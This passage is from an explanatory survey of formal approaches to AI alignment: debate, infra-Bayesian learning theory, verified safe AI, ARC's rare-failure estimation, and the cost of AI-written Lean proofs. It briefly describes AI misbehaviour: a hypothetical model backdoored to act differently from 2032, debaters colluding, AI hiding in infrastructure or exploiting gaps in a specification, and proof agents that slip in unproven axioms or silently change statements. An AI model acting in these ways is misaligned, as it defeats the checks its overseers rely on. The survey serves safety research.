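The theorem is still useful because it separates the one claim that has been proved from the claims that need other evidence. Without it, a developer might report that debate training went well but not explain why a good debater should be honest.

### Testing the assumptions

The first experiments tested only whether debate helps a judge who can see part of the evidence. In 2018 Irving and colleagues had two agents reveal pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier, each trying to get it to choose a different answer. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four, from 48.2% to 85.2%. The agents cannot misreport a pixel and neither needs a long argument, so this setting meets two of the hardest assumptions by design.

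Results with written arguments have been mixed. In experiments on questions about short stories, Parrish and colleagues did not find that debate helps judges, but a later team did. The later team attributed the difference partly to longer debates and to letting the judge ask questions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports a benefit. But higher average accuracy is weak evidence about obfuscation, because the worry is about the hardest cases. Irving thinks that most experiments since Barnes's have been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes would rather see well-trained judges spend a long time on each question and reach very high reliability than see another small but statistically significant improvement.

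In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train two debaters, Alice (the prover) and Bob (the estimator). Both started as the same one-billion-parameter Llama model and were given reading-comprehension questions, with larger language models as the judge. Bob was trained to reduce the squared difference between his probabilities and the judge's verdicts, and Alice was trained by reinforcement learning. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. In one debate from a run with a three-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and Bob gave each a probability of about 50%. An eight-billion-parameter model did no better after four days of training.

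Guan and Hou conclude that the right incentives do not guarantee that training will find the right strategy, and that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. Their results support the first point better than the second. Alice's behaviour hardly changed during training, so the debaters never came near the equilibrium that the theorem describes. This shows that the assumption about training can fail, but it might still hold for larger models. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among their limitations. They did not measure obfuscation, and they recommend getting reliable verdicts and sensible subclaims first and testing obfuscation only once training works.

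### Learning in a world the agent cannot model

Debate theorems concern one way of training, while the aim of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is to prove theorems about agents that learn from experience, whatever their design. Its typical result is a regret bound, which is a proven upper limit on an agent's regret. Regret is the reward the agent would have earned by following the best strategy from the start, minus the reward it did earn.

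Suppose an agent's regret after *N* decisions is at most 10√*N*. Its average loss per decision is then at most 1 after 100 decisions, 0.1 after 10,000, and 0.01 after a million. The agent therefore learns to do almost as well as the best strategy, and the bound limits how long this can take.

Standard results of this kind often assume realizability, meaning that the true world is among the hypotheses the agent considers. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule can predict reasonably well without this assumption, but existing proofs that it acts well rely on the assumption. Realizability is implausible for an advanced AI system because its world includes people, other AI systems and the system itself, and no agent can hold a complete model of a world that contains that agent.

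For example, suppose an agent repeatedly guesses whether a prize is on the left or the right. It considers two hypotheses, that the prize is on the left 90% of the time or on the right 90% of the time, and slightly favours the first. In fact, someone predicts the agent's choice and puts the prize on the other side. The agent chooses left and finds the prize on the right, so it becomes about 90% confident in the second hypothesis. It then chooses right and finds the prize on the left, which returns it to its original beliefs. It loses every time, although it could win half the time by tossing a coin that the predictor cannot foresee, so its regret grows by half a prize every round.

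Kosoy wants bounds that still hold in such cases. Her approach, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst case. One hypothesis is that the prize could be on either side for any reason. Choosing left or right then has a worst case of zero, while tossing the coin has a worst case of one half, so the agent tosses the coin. The hypothesis is true even though it leaves out almost everything about the predictor.

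In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved regret bounds for agents that repeatedly choose among a set of options and consider hypotheses of this kind. In many natural cases, the regret grows no faster than roughly √*N*. She also proved lower bounds, which show that the quantities in her formula are in some sense necessary. She acknowledges several limitations. In one special case, her upper bound is proportional to the square of the problem's dimension *D*, while earlier work achieved a bound proportional to *D*, so hers is ten times weaker for a problem with ten dimensions. Her bound also holds only on average, and she does not know when such an algorithm can run efficiently.

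*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the theory to problems in which an action affects the agent's later situation. One type of hypothesis in the paper specifies only a recommended action for each situation and a guaranteed minimum value for following the recommendation. It doesn't predict what other actions would lead to. An agent could use such partial advice without understanding the rest of its world.

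These bounds compare the agent's reward with the highest reward it could guarantee from a true hypothesis alone, which may be a low standard. Suppose the prize is always on the left, but the agent's only hypothesis is that the prize could be on either side each time. The agent will keep choosing by coin toss and win half the time when it could win every time, yet it has no regret by this measure. A regret bound also takes the reward as given, so it offers no protection if developers reward the wrong thing. And because it limits total loss, it does not by itself rule out a single fatal mistake during learning.

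So far, the agenda has clarified what guarantees an agent can have when its model of the world is incomplete, but it has not produced a method for training large networks. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the first working infra-Bayesian learner. In a test environment, it had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learners, which is encouraging but unsurprising for an agent designed to maximise its worst-case outcome. It also chose correctly in Newcomb's problem, where a box contains money only if someone predicted that the agent would leave a second, smaller prize behind. The learner handles only problems in which its actions do not affect the situation it faces next, so researchers cannot yet use it to study irreversible mistakes.

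## Certifying a particular AI system by proof or by estimate

Theorems about debate or learning apply to whatever system the training produces, as long as their assumptions hold. A developer about to release a particular system may want a formal claim about that system instead. Researchers have tried two kinds. A proof shows that the system meets a specification in every case the proof covers. An estimate gives the probability that the system will fail, calculated from its internal structure. Researchers can revise the estimate when they notice something new.

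### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want such systems to come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it does not.

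Suppose a neural network controls the drain of a tank 10 metres deep. The world model tracks the water level hour by hour. Each hour, between 0 and 2 metres of water flow in, and an open drain removes 3 metres. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10 metres. The verifier needs to check only that the network opens the drain whenever the level is above 8 metres. If the level is at most 8, it is at most 10 an hour later. If it is between 8 and 10, the drain is open, and an hour later the level is at most 10 + 2 − 3 = 9. The tank therefore never overflows, however long the system runs.

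This world model allows any inflow from 0 to 2 metres an hour rather than predicting one, and the proof covers every possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in the same way, because a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would amount to an AGI. But less can be proved when the range is wider. If the inflow could reach 4 metres an hour, no controller could keep the tank from overflowing. Similarly, a model in which people might do anything would be true, but hardly any system that talks to people could be proved harmless under it.

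The proof also doesn't cover anything the model leaves out. This model checks the tank's level only once an hour, so it misses a surge that overfills the tank before the drain catches up.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank many versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table lists some of these versions.

| Part | Weak version | Stronger version | Very ambitious version |
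|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Models proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification | A rule in ordinary language, interpreted by another AI | Handwritten formal rules for a few properties | A complete description of everything people might want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A search that reports how many cases it has not yet covered | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

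A guarantee can combine parts from different columns, and a weak part limits the whole guarantee. Suppose the world model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step. Even a perfect proof then shows only that the system has at least a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps. Raising that to 99% would require the chance of error to be at most about 1 in 100,000 per step.

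People are unlikely to write such an accurate model of complex surroundings by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn one. As an agent acts, it would refine a predictive model and build a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The guarantee would then depend on how closely the two models match, including in situations the agent has not met.

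### Proving facts about a neural network

In the tank example, someone still has to prove that the network opens the drain above 8 metres. One simple method is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose that at level *h* the network calculates

*s* = max(0, *h* − 6) − max(0, *h* − 8),

and opens the drain if *s* is at least 1. When *h* is between 8 and 10, the first term is between 2 and 4 and the second is between 0 and 2. This shows only that *s* is at least 2 − 2 = 0, which is not enough. In fact, *s* is always 2 in this range. The bound is too low because the method ignores the connection between the terms, which rise and fall together.

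Splitting the range solves the problem. From 8 to 9 metres, the first term is at least 2 and the second at most 1. From 9 to 10 metres, the first is at least 3 and the second at most 2. In both halves *s* is at least 1, which proves that the drain opens.

The number of pieces can grow very quickly. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and halving the range of every pixel produces 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces, a number with 237 digits. Good verifiers avoid most of these splits, but Agarwal (2026) points out in *No Certificate for Alignment* that verification is NP-hard for feedforward networks, in which information flows only from input to output. This means no known method is fast for every such network.

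Agarwal also argues that no practical verifier covering an unlimited range of inputs can be both sound (it never approves an unsafe system) and complete (it approves every safe one). The first attempt on the tank network was sound and fast, but it failed to approve a safe controller. Agarwal concludes that nobody can formally certify alignment over open-ended inputs. Like Nayebi's result about checking every possible agent, this still allows a proof about one network, particularly if its designers made it easy to verify.

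Existing proofs about trained networks are much narrower than a claim about alignment. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, wrote in *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (2022) that the best methods could prove that no tiny change to a particular image would change a classifier's answer. This worked for small image classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR, two standard sets of small pictures. Such a proof covers only that image and tiny variations of it, and it does not show that the classifier's answer is right.

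Control systems raise a different problem, because a network's actions affect its later inputs. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that it may not be feasible to find an exact proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and considers neural certificates a promising alternative. The classic certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that keeps falling until a system settles down. Showing that a system has such a function proves that it is stable. Finding one is hard, but an AI can search for it and a small trusted program can check the result. If the certificate is itself a neural network, that program still has to prove something about a network, though perhaps a much smaller one.

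### The size of the theorem

Leike imagined stating "this system is fully aligned" as a theorem about GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the theorem would take up at least 175 gigabytes, and it would have to cover about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

The theorem is hard to prove because the model's parameters interact, so nobody can check them one at a time. Its length alone would not make it hard. A statement that none of a billion listed numbers is negative is very long, but a computer can prove it by reading the list. Leike also raised two problems that would remain for a small model. The specification would probably have to come from another neural network that had learned what people value, and that network would make mistakes. The proof would also have to cover every possible input, and most of these are random noise that the system may never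 receive.

He hoped for a way around the first difficulty. If researchers understood every neuron in a model, they might be able to write a much shorter proof. A model with far fewer parameters might also have the same abilities, and developers could then use it and prove theorems about it instead.

In a small example Tegmark has described, a neural network learned to add numbers, and an automated tool then extracted the network's method and wrote it as a Python program. A proof in Dafny showed that the program adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Developers can run the program and discard the network. If they keep the network, they also have to prove that it matches the program on every input, which brings back much of the original problem.

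Many of the things that language models do may not have a short exact description, as addition does. A model that answers history questions has to store many separate facts, so any equivalent description has to contain them too. General skills, such as arithmetic or following a rule, are more likely than knowledge to have a shorter description.

### Whether anyone can model the world

Even a small and well-understood AI system has effects that are hard to describe. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like complete symbolic rules. He adds that even with such rules, it would be very difficult to get models and data on starting conditions accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about real-world AI systems.

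Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's post that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have reliable models built on it. Another commenter answered that nobody could predict the details of how water freezes from fundamental physics without ever having seen ice. In practice, scientists use measurements to choose their approximations. A third commenter thought the fundamental laws do determine how water freezes, but probably agreed with the sceptics about formal verification. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

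Omohundro's better argument is that engineers can design new systems so that proofs are possible, as in the tank example, rather than having to verify existing ones. This helps with a system's own behaviour but much less with its effects on everything else. One commenter illustrated the difference with ordinary software. A proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, or that attackers cannot take it over. It is far harder to prove that the program's innocent-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. That would require a model of every server the program might contact, and the commenter expected biology to be harder still.

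Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the general objection. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. This is true, but the guarantee may become too weak to use. Another is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so if AI can be dangerous, accurate models must be possible. This does not quite follow. A planner has to predict only the results of the plan it chooses, and can correct its mistakes along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. The planner's predictions may also be in a form that people cannot check.

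Their third reply is more convincing. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write one down even if it cannot support a guarantee.

When someone asked Omohundro whether he hoped to prove that a system like a human brain would always act safely, he said he was concentrating on protecting infrastructure, such as software, cryptography and the hardware that AI runs on. The questioner thought this would be a useful supplement but only a partial solution, because a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that AI systems hiding in this way could be a huge problem.

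### How ARIA changed its plans

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the British research agency ARIA began in 2024 under Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", which would verify what a system proposed to do.

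The programme had planned to pay a team to develop machine-learning systems for this purpose, but ARIA cancelled that part in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. He also thought ARIA was more likely than not to reject every team that applied. The agency moved the £18 million to software tools for building and checking proofs.

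Ammann, who has since taken over as director, gave a second reason for changing course in May 2026. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. It now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects have received £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The projects include work on containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA accepts proposals for a few more projects each quarter, and the current round closes on 31 October 2026. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

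Some of the more fundamental research continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on certificates and on a logic for verified machine learning as active. It lists other projects as closed, including Kosoy's on learning theory and one on neural-network verification.

ARIA gave the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers as its reasons for the change, so the change doesn't show that guarantees for powerful AI are impossible. But the programme is no longer mainly a test of whether proofs can make a general-purpose AI system safe to deploy. If the cybersecurity projects succeed, they will show that AI can help prove ordinary software safe, which is an easier claim to establish.

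### Parts of a system that suit full proof

Full proof naturally suits ordinary code, and cybersecurity is a strong reason to cover every case. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* points out that a defender has to secure every entry point because an attacker needs only one sequence of flaws that works. It cites a flaw that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running one of the world's most secure operating systems.

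Full proofs have already worked for some software of this kind. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Its verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's preferred example of a use for ARIA's new tools was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems now use the internet to send messages that used to travel over dedicated wires.

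The table gives some components that suit proof and shows where each proof stops.

| Component | What a proof can show | What the proof does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules around an AI agent | The agent cannot read or change files without permission | What it does with the files it may use |
| Firewall for a power station | Only messages from approved senders get through | Whether an approved sender's command is sensible |
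| Program translated from C to Rust | The new program behaves like the old one on all permitted inputs | Mistakes already in the old program |
| Scheduler for a data centre | No customer exceeds an agreed share of computing power | What customers use the computing power for |
| Backup controller for a vehicle | The backup keeps the vehicle within safe limits in the situations modelled | Situations outside the model |

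The last row shows how a proof can help even when a system contains neural networks that nobody can verify. Engineers can specify that a car must keep a certain distance from every obstacle, even though no one can specify exactly what counts as recognising a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend adding a monitor that detects when the car has left the conditions its world model covers and then hands control to a simpler backup system with fewer safety requirements.

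Kosoy's idea of acting on an AI's proposals only if they come with a proof also suits interfaces between people and AI systems. A small checker could reject any program from an untrusted AI unless the AI also supplies a valid proof that the program meets its specification. Dalrymple thinks this is much harder to cheat than an ordinary test, because the AI has to prove the program is correct in every case. An AI could still exploit a gap in the specification.

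### The presumption of independence

Component proofs do not cover what the network at the centre of an AI system will do within its permissions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research organisation, hopes to estimate this. ARC has described its work as trying to combine formal verification with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

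ARC's main idea is the heuristic argument, a formal but revisable estimate that assumes things are independent until someone points out a connection. Suppose that *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the results of three fair coin tosses, each true or false, and consider the statement

(*x*₁ or *x*₂) and (*x*₁ or *x*₃).

Each bracket is true with probability 0.75, because it fails only if both of its coins come up false. If the brackets were independent, the whole statement would be true with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. But both brackets contain *x*₁. Half the time *x*₁ is true, which makes both brackets true. When *x*₁ is false, the statement is true only if *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both true, which happens a quarter of the time. The corrected estimate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, which is also the exact answer.

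Researchers could prove that answer by checking all eight combinations. With 100 coins there would be about 10³⁰ combinations, but the first estimate would still take only one multiplication per bracket. Researchers could then correct it for each connection they noticed.

Mathematicians already reason this way. ARC refers to a paper in which Timothy Gowers asks why they sometimes believe that unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, are probably true. Around a million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If numbers were prime at random with that probability, there would be about 2,620 ways to write a million as the sum of two primes. But nearly all primes are odd, and if one of two numbers that add up to a million is odd, so is the other. Correcting for this doubles the estimate to about 5,240, and the true number is 5,402. The match is partly luck, because the estimate still ignores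 divisibility by 3 and 5, but the estimate helps explain why mathematicians don't expect the conjecture to fail for large numbers.

A heuristic argument provides much weaker protection than a proof. When the range method ignored the connection between two terms in the tank network, its answer was too cautious but never wrong. Assuming independence can make an estimate too high or too low, and correcting for only some of the connections can make it worse. Suppose the statement above has a third bracket, (not *x*₁ or *x*₄). The true probability is now 0.375, and full independence gives 0.422. Correcting only for the connection between the first two brackets gives 0.625 × 0.75 = 0.469, which doubles the error. An AI developer who looked only for connections that made the system seem safer could reach a reassuring estimate without saying anything false.

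### Competing with random sampling

ARC wants these estimates mainly for failures too rare to appear in tests. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that travels a million miles without a failure. A car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of doing this, so the test does not establish that the failure rate is lower. For 95% confidence that it is, the car would have to travel about three million miles without a failure. At the same confidence, showing that an AI system fails less than once in a billion answers would require about three billion answers without a failure.

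*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) illustrates why such rare failures matter with a hypothetical model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Inputs indicating that year may be extremely rare during testing but would be everywhere in 2032. Hilton, who works at ARC, thinks methods that examine a model's internals are more promising here than those that only look at its answers.

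Suppose that a model fails only when three internal features are active together, and that each is active for one input in 1,000. Researchers can measure how often each feature is active with tens of thousands of samples. If the features are independent, the model fails once in a billion inputs, which is too rare to measure easily by direct sampling. But if all three respond to the same thing, such as a date, they may be active together once in 1,000 inputs. An estimate that assumes independence would then be too low by a factor of a million, so its usefulness depends on finding the shared cause.

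Estimates are also meant to help train safer models. 4o4 AI's *Competing with sampling* summarises ARC's plan, in which developers would build a detector for catastrophic outputs and use it in adversarial training, which looks for a model's failures and trains against them. Ordinary sampling helps little if the detector never goes off. An estimate based on the model's structure could show whether training is making a catastrophe less likely even when nobody has seen one. This assumes that the detector recognises every catastrophe, and building such a detector is another specification problem.

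Since 2025 ARC has organised its research around the single test of whether such methods can beat random sampling. Hilton calls the underlying idea the matching sampling principle and presents it as a formal definition of what mechanistic interpretability should achieve. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, the goal is a method whose predictions about a network's outputs are certifiably at least as accurate as those from sampling.

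In the coin example, the first estimate, 0.5625, was wrong by 0.0625. Sampling has the same typical error after 60 random trials, so a single multiplication did as well as 60 samples. Accounting for the shared coin removed the error, which no number of samples can be relied on to do.

Estimating how often a network fails is a more concrete goal than understanding the network, because researchers can measure whether they have succeeded. But for very rare failures, it matters how they measure error. A million samples will almost certainly contain no example of a one-in-a-billion failure, so sampling gives an estimate of zero. That estimate is off by only one in a billion, but a method that always answers "zero" would do just as well. For safety, the estimate has to be roughly right relative to the true rate, for example by distinguishing one in a billion from one in a thousand.

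One of ARC's researchers wrote that its theoretical work advanced faster in 2025 than at any time since 2022. ARC reports that it has developed fairly general methods competitive with sampling for problems that reduce to finding the average of a product of random quantities. Hilton's team has also tried several ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs in language models with one to four layers. These models are very small, and the methods may not work on large ones.

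A more basic problem is finding the explanations. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by David Matolcsi, discusses the hope that researchers could train explanations as they train models. A language model learns that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack" without deriving it, and the explanation would have to include such facts without deriving them either. The explanation might then be about as large as the model, so people could not read it. That need not matter if they only want a probability from it. But training would also have to find the connections that make a catastrophe more likely, and in the example with three features, missing one such connection changed the answer by a factor of a million.

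ARC is still small. Shallow Review estimates that one to ten people work full-time on this approach. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's returning executive director calls the research "an ambitious bet" and expects the organisation to grow rapidly. ARC has yet to extend its general methods from random quantities to trained networks, whose parameters are not random.

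## What proving and machine-checking a result costs

Nobody can yet prove much about a large network, which is why ARC looks for estimates instead. Proofs about ordinary code and simplified agents are feasible, so whether to attempt one depends largely on the resources it requires. For decades, the main resource required was expert time.

The seL4 kernel is the standard example. Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished the first full proof in 2009 and described the effort in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20. Nine of those went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and Klein and colleagues thought that proving a similar kernel correct would take only about six. The proof assumed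 that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware were correct. Their later proof for the binary code removes only the assumption about the compiler, and only on some processors.

### A forecast about AI provers

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a forum post written by an undergraduate around the start of 2025, predicted that AI would soon make proofs much easier to produce. OpenAI had just announced its o3 model, and AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The student argued that formal mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a program can grade every attempt. The student expected models to write near-superhuman Lean proofs within months, and thought alignment theorists had two or three months to prepare by agreeing on formal definitions and each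 drawing up 100 to 1,000 questions for the new systems. The student also wanted the field to insist on machine-checked proofs, because most models glossed over the gaps in proofs they could not finish.

One commenter agreed with the general direction but thought the window might last several years. Another asked to see the question bank. The student replied that it didn't exist because nobody could write the questions yet. The student had spent a few weeks learning Lean and found that its users had not defined most of the objects the questions would be about. These included probabilistic networks, Nash equilibria (sets of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone) and computational complexity (how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size). The student started a project to define them, but it soon grew too big for one person, and the winter break ended.

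The provers came later than the student expected. According to Nikhil Garg's *EconCSLib* (2026), leading models could first check serious research in Lean in early 2026, about a year after the post. The missing definitions have taken even longer. In June 2026, Garg left two papers partly formalised because Lean's libraries still lacked results about complexity that the papers depend on.

People can share the work of writing formal definitions. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop whose members formalised the prime number theorem, a result about how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The members added definitions and intermediate results to Lean's library that anyone can now reuse, which makes later work easier and faster. Alignment researchers benefit when mathematicians add probability theory to the library, but they will probably have to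 write the definitions of corrigibility themselves.

### The price of one paper

Garg's project provides an unusually complete record of what autoformalisation costs, that is, using an AI model to translate ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language. Garg's agent, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reads a paper, writes its definitions and theorems in Lean and tries to prove them, following the paper's own proofs where it can. By 11 June 2026 it had finished 11 papers, seven of Garg's own and four classics, and part of three more.

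AI companies price text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Garg counted 22.8 billion tokens for 13 papers and about five others in progress. At OpenAI's list price, these tokens would have cost $16,416. That is about $1,300 per finished paper, or about $900 per paper if the unfinished ones are included. The true figure is higher, because Garg often used a fast mode that costs twice as much.

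Hardly anyone would pay that price today, because a subscription costs $200 a month and one paper uses a little less than a week's allowance, which comes to under $50. OpenAI covers the difference, and Garg, who received his subscription free, says the project would not otherwise fit an academic budget. The list price might also fall, since about two-thirds of it was for cached input (text the model had already processed and was reading again). An agent that reread less would be much cheaper.

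The table shows five of the papers. The AI judge is the same model, used a second time to compare each formal statement with the original.

| Paper | Lines of Lean | Statements the AI judge passed | Statements people had reviewed | What came up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College admissions and stable marriage (1962) | 388 | 7 of 7 | 0 | Most of the code had moved to the shared library |
| Rating systems for sellers (2025) | 601 | 17 of 17 | 10 | A missing assumption |
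| Bias in demographic prediction (2025) | 26,044 | 30 of 32 | 0 | A step too vague to follow, so the Lean proof takes another route |
| Accuracy and diversity in recommendations (2024), partly formalised | 48,376 | 27 of 27 | 0 | A bound that seems to lack a factor of 2 |
| Surge pricing for drivers (2022) | 142,131 | 24 of 24 | 0 | The agent wrote long detours to avoid dividing by a number that could never be zero |

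The surge-pricing proof is about 70% as long as the original seL4 proof, and the agent produced it using roughly a week's allowance. Comparing lengths overstates the agent's achievement, because Garg describes its code as bloated and messier than a person's would be. Proving economics theorems also differs from proving that C code matches a specification. But even after a generous correction for both, the cost of writing proofs has fallen very far.

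The dollar figures leave out Garg's own time. He wrote no Lean, but he watched the agent and stepped in when it got stuck. Sometimes it assumed an intermediate result instead of proving it, or tried to prove that something holds at every point when the paper's result allowed exceptions with probability zero. He recorded these mistakes in instructions for later runs, and the agent now needs less help. On Lean Zulip (2025), a chat forum for Lean users, Auguste Poiroux described similar work behind an AI formalisation of a stronger prime number theorem. People wrote the plan that the agent followed, with some informal proofs from a language model, and refined it whenever the agent struggled.

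Harder results still cost far more. *AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which Claude wrote six billion tokens over eleven days. At $30 per million tokens, the price Garg used for GPT-5.5's output, those tokens alone would cost $180,000. Mathematicians also supplied the formal statements and stayed involved throughout.

Formalising a single theorem costs a few dollars. Jana and colleagues added their own system to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and tested it on theorems that had no public Lean version. Within four attempts, at $1.55 each, it produced a formal version with the right meaning 79.8% of the time. Claude Code alone did so 41.9% of the time. But success depends heavily on the problems. On Lean's public leaderboard of hard formalisation problems, the top system had solved 264 by early September 2026, while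 Jana and colleagues report that no model can prove more than 20% of the theorems in ArXivLean, a test set taken from recent research papers.

### The errors Garg found

Garg had found no fatal mistakes in any paper. The missing assumption is typical of the problems he did find. One theorem about seller ratings states that the variance of a rating, a measure of how much it fluctuates, strictly decreases under certain conditions. But if every buyer likes the product, the variance is already zero and cannot decrease. The theorem is true only if the chance of a good rating is strictly between 0 and 1, which the paper assumed without stating. The missing factor of 2 was in a bound for finite cases, and the corrected bound still supports the paper's main conclusion.

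For these papers, machine-checking led to small repairs and more confidence in results that were already sound. The sample is favourable because four of the papers are widely studied classics and Garg had inside knowledge of seven others. Alignment papers that few people have read may contain worse errors.

Some papers never got a verdict. Garg set at least one aside because it skips details that GPT-5.5 could neither fill in nor refute. He is waiting for a stronger model. Until then, nobody can tell from Lean whether the gap is a harmless omission or a mistake.

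### What Lean cannot check

Garg calls a paper "formalised" when the agent claims to have translated its statements correctly and Lean has accepted the proofs. The translation needs its own check, because Lean checks the proofs only against the formal statements and cannot compare those with the paper.

Suppose an AI translates the off-switch theorem into Lean and stores *U*, the good that the robot's action would do, as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). In the theorem, a robot is unsure if it gives some probability to *U* < 0. No natural number is negative, so no robot could be unsure. The statement "every unsure robot does better by waiting" would then be true only because there would be no unsure robots. Lean would accept a very short proof of it, but the proof would establish nothing about off switches.

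Translation errors are common. Jana and colleagues cite a test called ShadowBench, in which the best agent wrote formal versions of research-level statements. Lean accepted 61.8% of these versions as well-formed, but only 11.2% of all the versions matched the meaning of the original, so fewer than one in five accepted statements was right. Agents also tend to repair a faulty step in a proof without mentioning it. This helps someone who wants the theorem, but not a reviewer who wants to know whether the original argument works.

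Garg also uses AI to try to catch such errors. One copy of the model, which has not seen the paper, translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and another copy compares the result with the original statement. The second copy passed 290 of 293 statements across all 14 papers. But it is the same model that wrote the translations, and Garg warns that it may make the same mistakes.

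People had reviewed only 10 of the 293 statements, all in one paper, and had marked two as uncertain. The AI judge had passed everything in that paper. Two doubtful cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that the judge's approval cannot replace a person's.

In principle this work is not expensive. The papers average 21 statements each, so a reviewer who spent 20 minutes on each would finish a paper in seven hours. But qualified reviewers are hard to find, because they have to know both Lean and the field. They must also check the definitions that the statements rely on. If a theorem states that some quantity is convex, for example, its meaning depends on how a library file defines "convex". Garg gives the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one. He admits he cannot easily tell whether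 the definition is right, although he is an expert on the subject and the project is his own.

Reviewers also have to look for unfinished proofs. Lean's `sorry` command stands in for a missing proof and lets the rest of the file compile. It is useful while someone is building a long argument and easy to find afterwards with a search.

Hidden axioms are a little harder to spot. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, which most mathematicians accept, and users can add others. An agent that cannot prove that a training process converges could add an axiom stating that it does, and Lean would then accept any valid proof that relies on it. If the new axiom contradicts what Lean can already prove, every statement becomes provable, including false ones. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list also reveals placeholders, so a reviewer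 should ask for it before reading anything else.

An agent can also turn the missing step into an assumption of the theorem. The assumption is visible in the theorem's statement and may be quite reasonable. Garg did this with standard results about complexity that Lean's libraries lacked. The theorem is correct but weaker than the one in the paper, and a reader who sees only "verified in Lean" will not know that.

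### Programs that read each other's code

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Colomban Duclaux and colleagues use AI agents in a similar way on an alignment problem. Methods such as debate rely on AI systems to challenge each other, and would fail if the systems secretly cooperated. The theory behind the paper covers an extreme case in which each system can read the other's source code and act on what it can prove about that code. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions and statements, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code. The project produced some 159,000 lines in about two months, with no placeholders and no axioms beyond the standard three.

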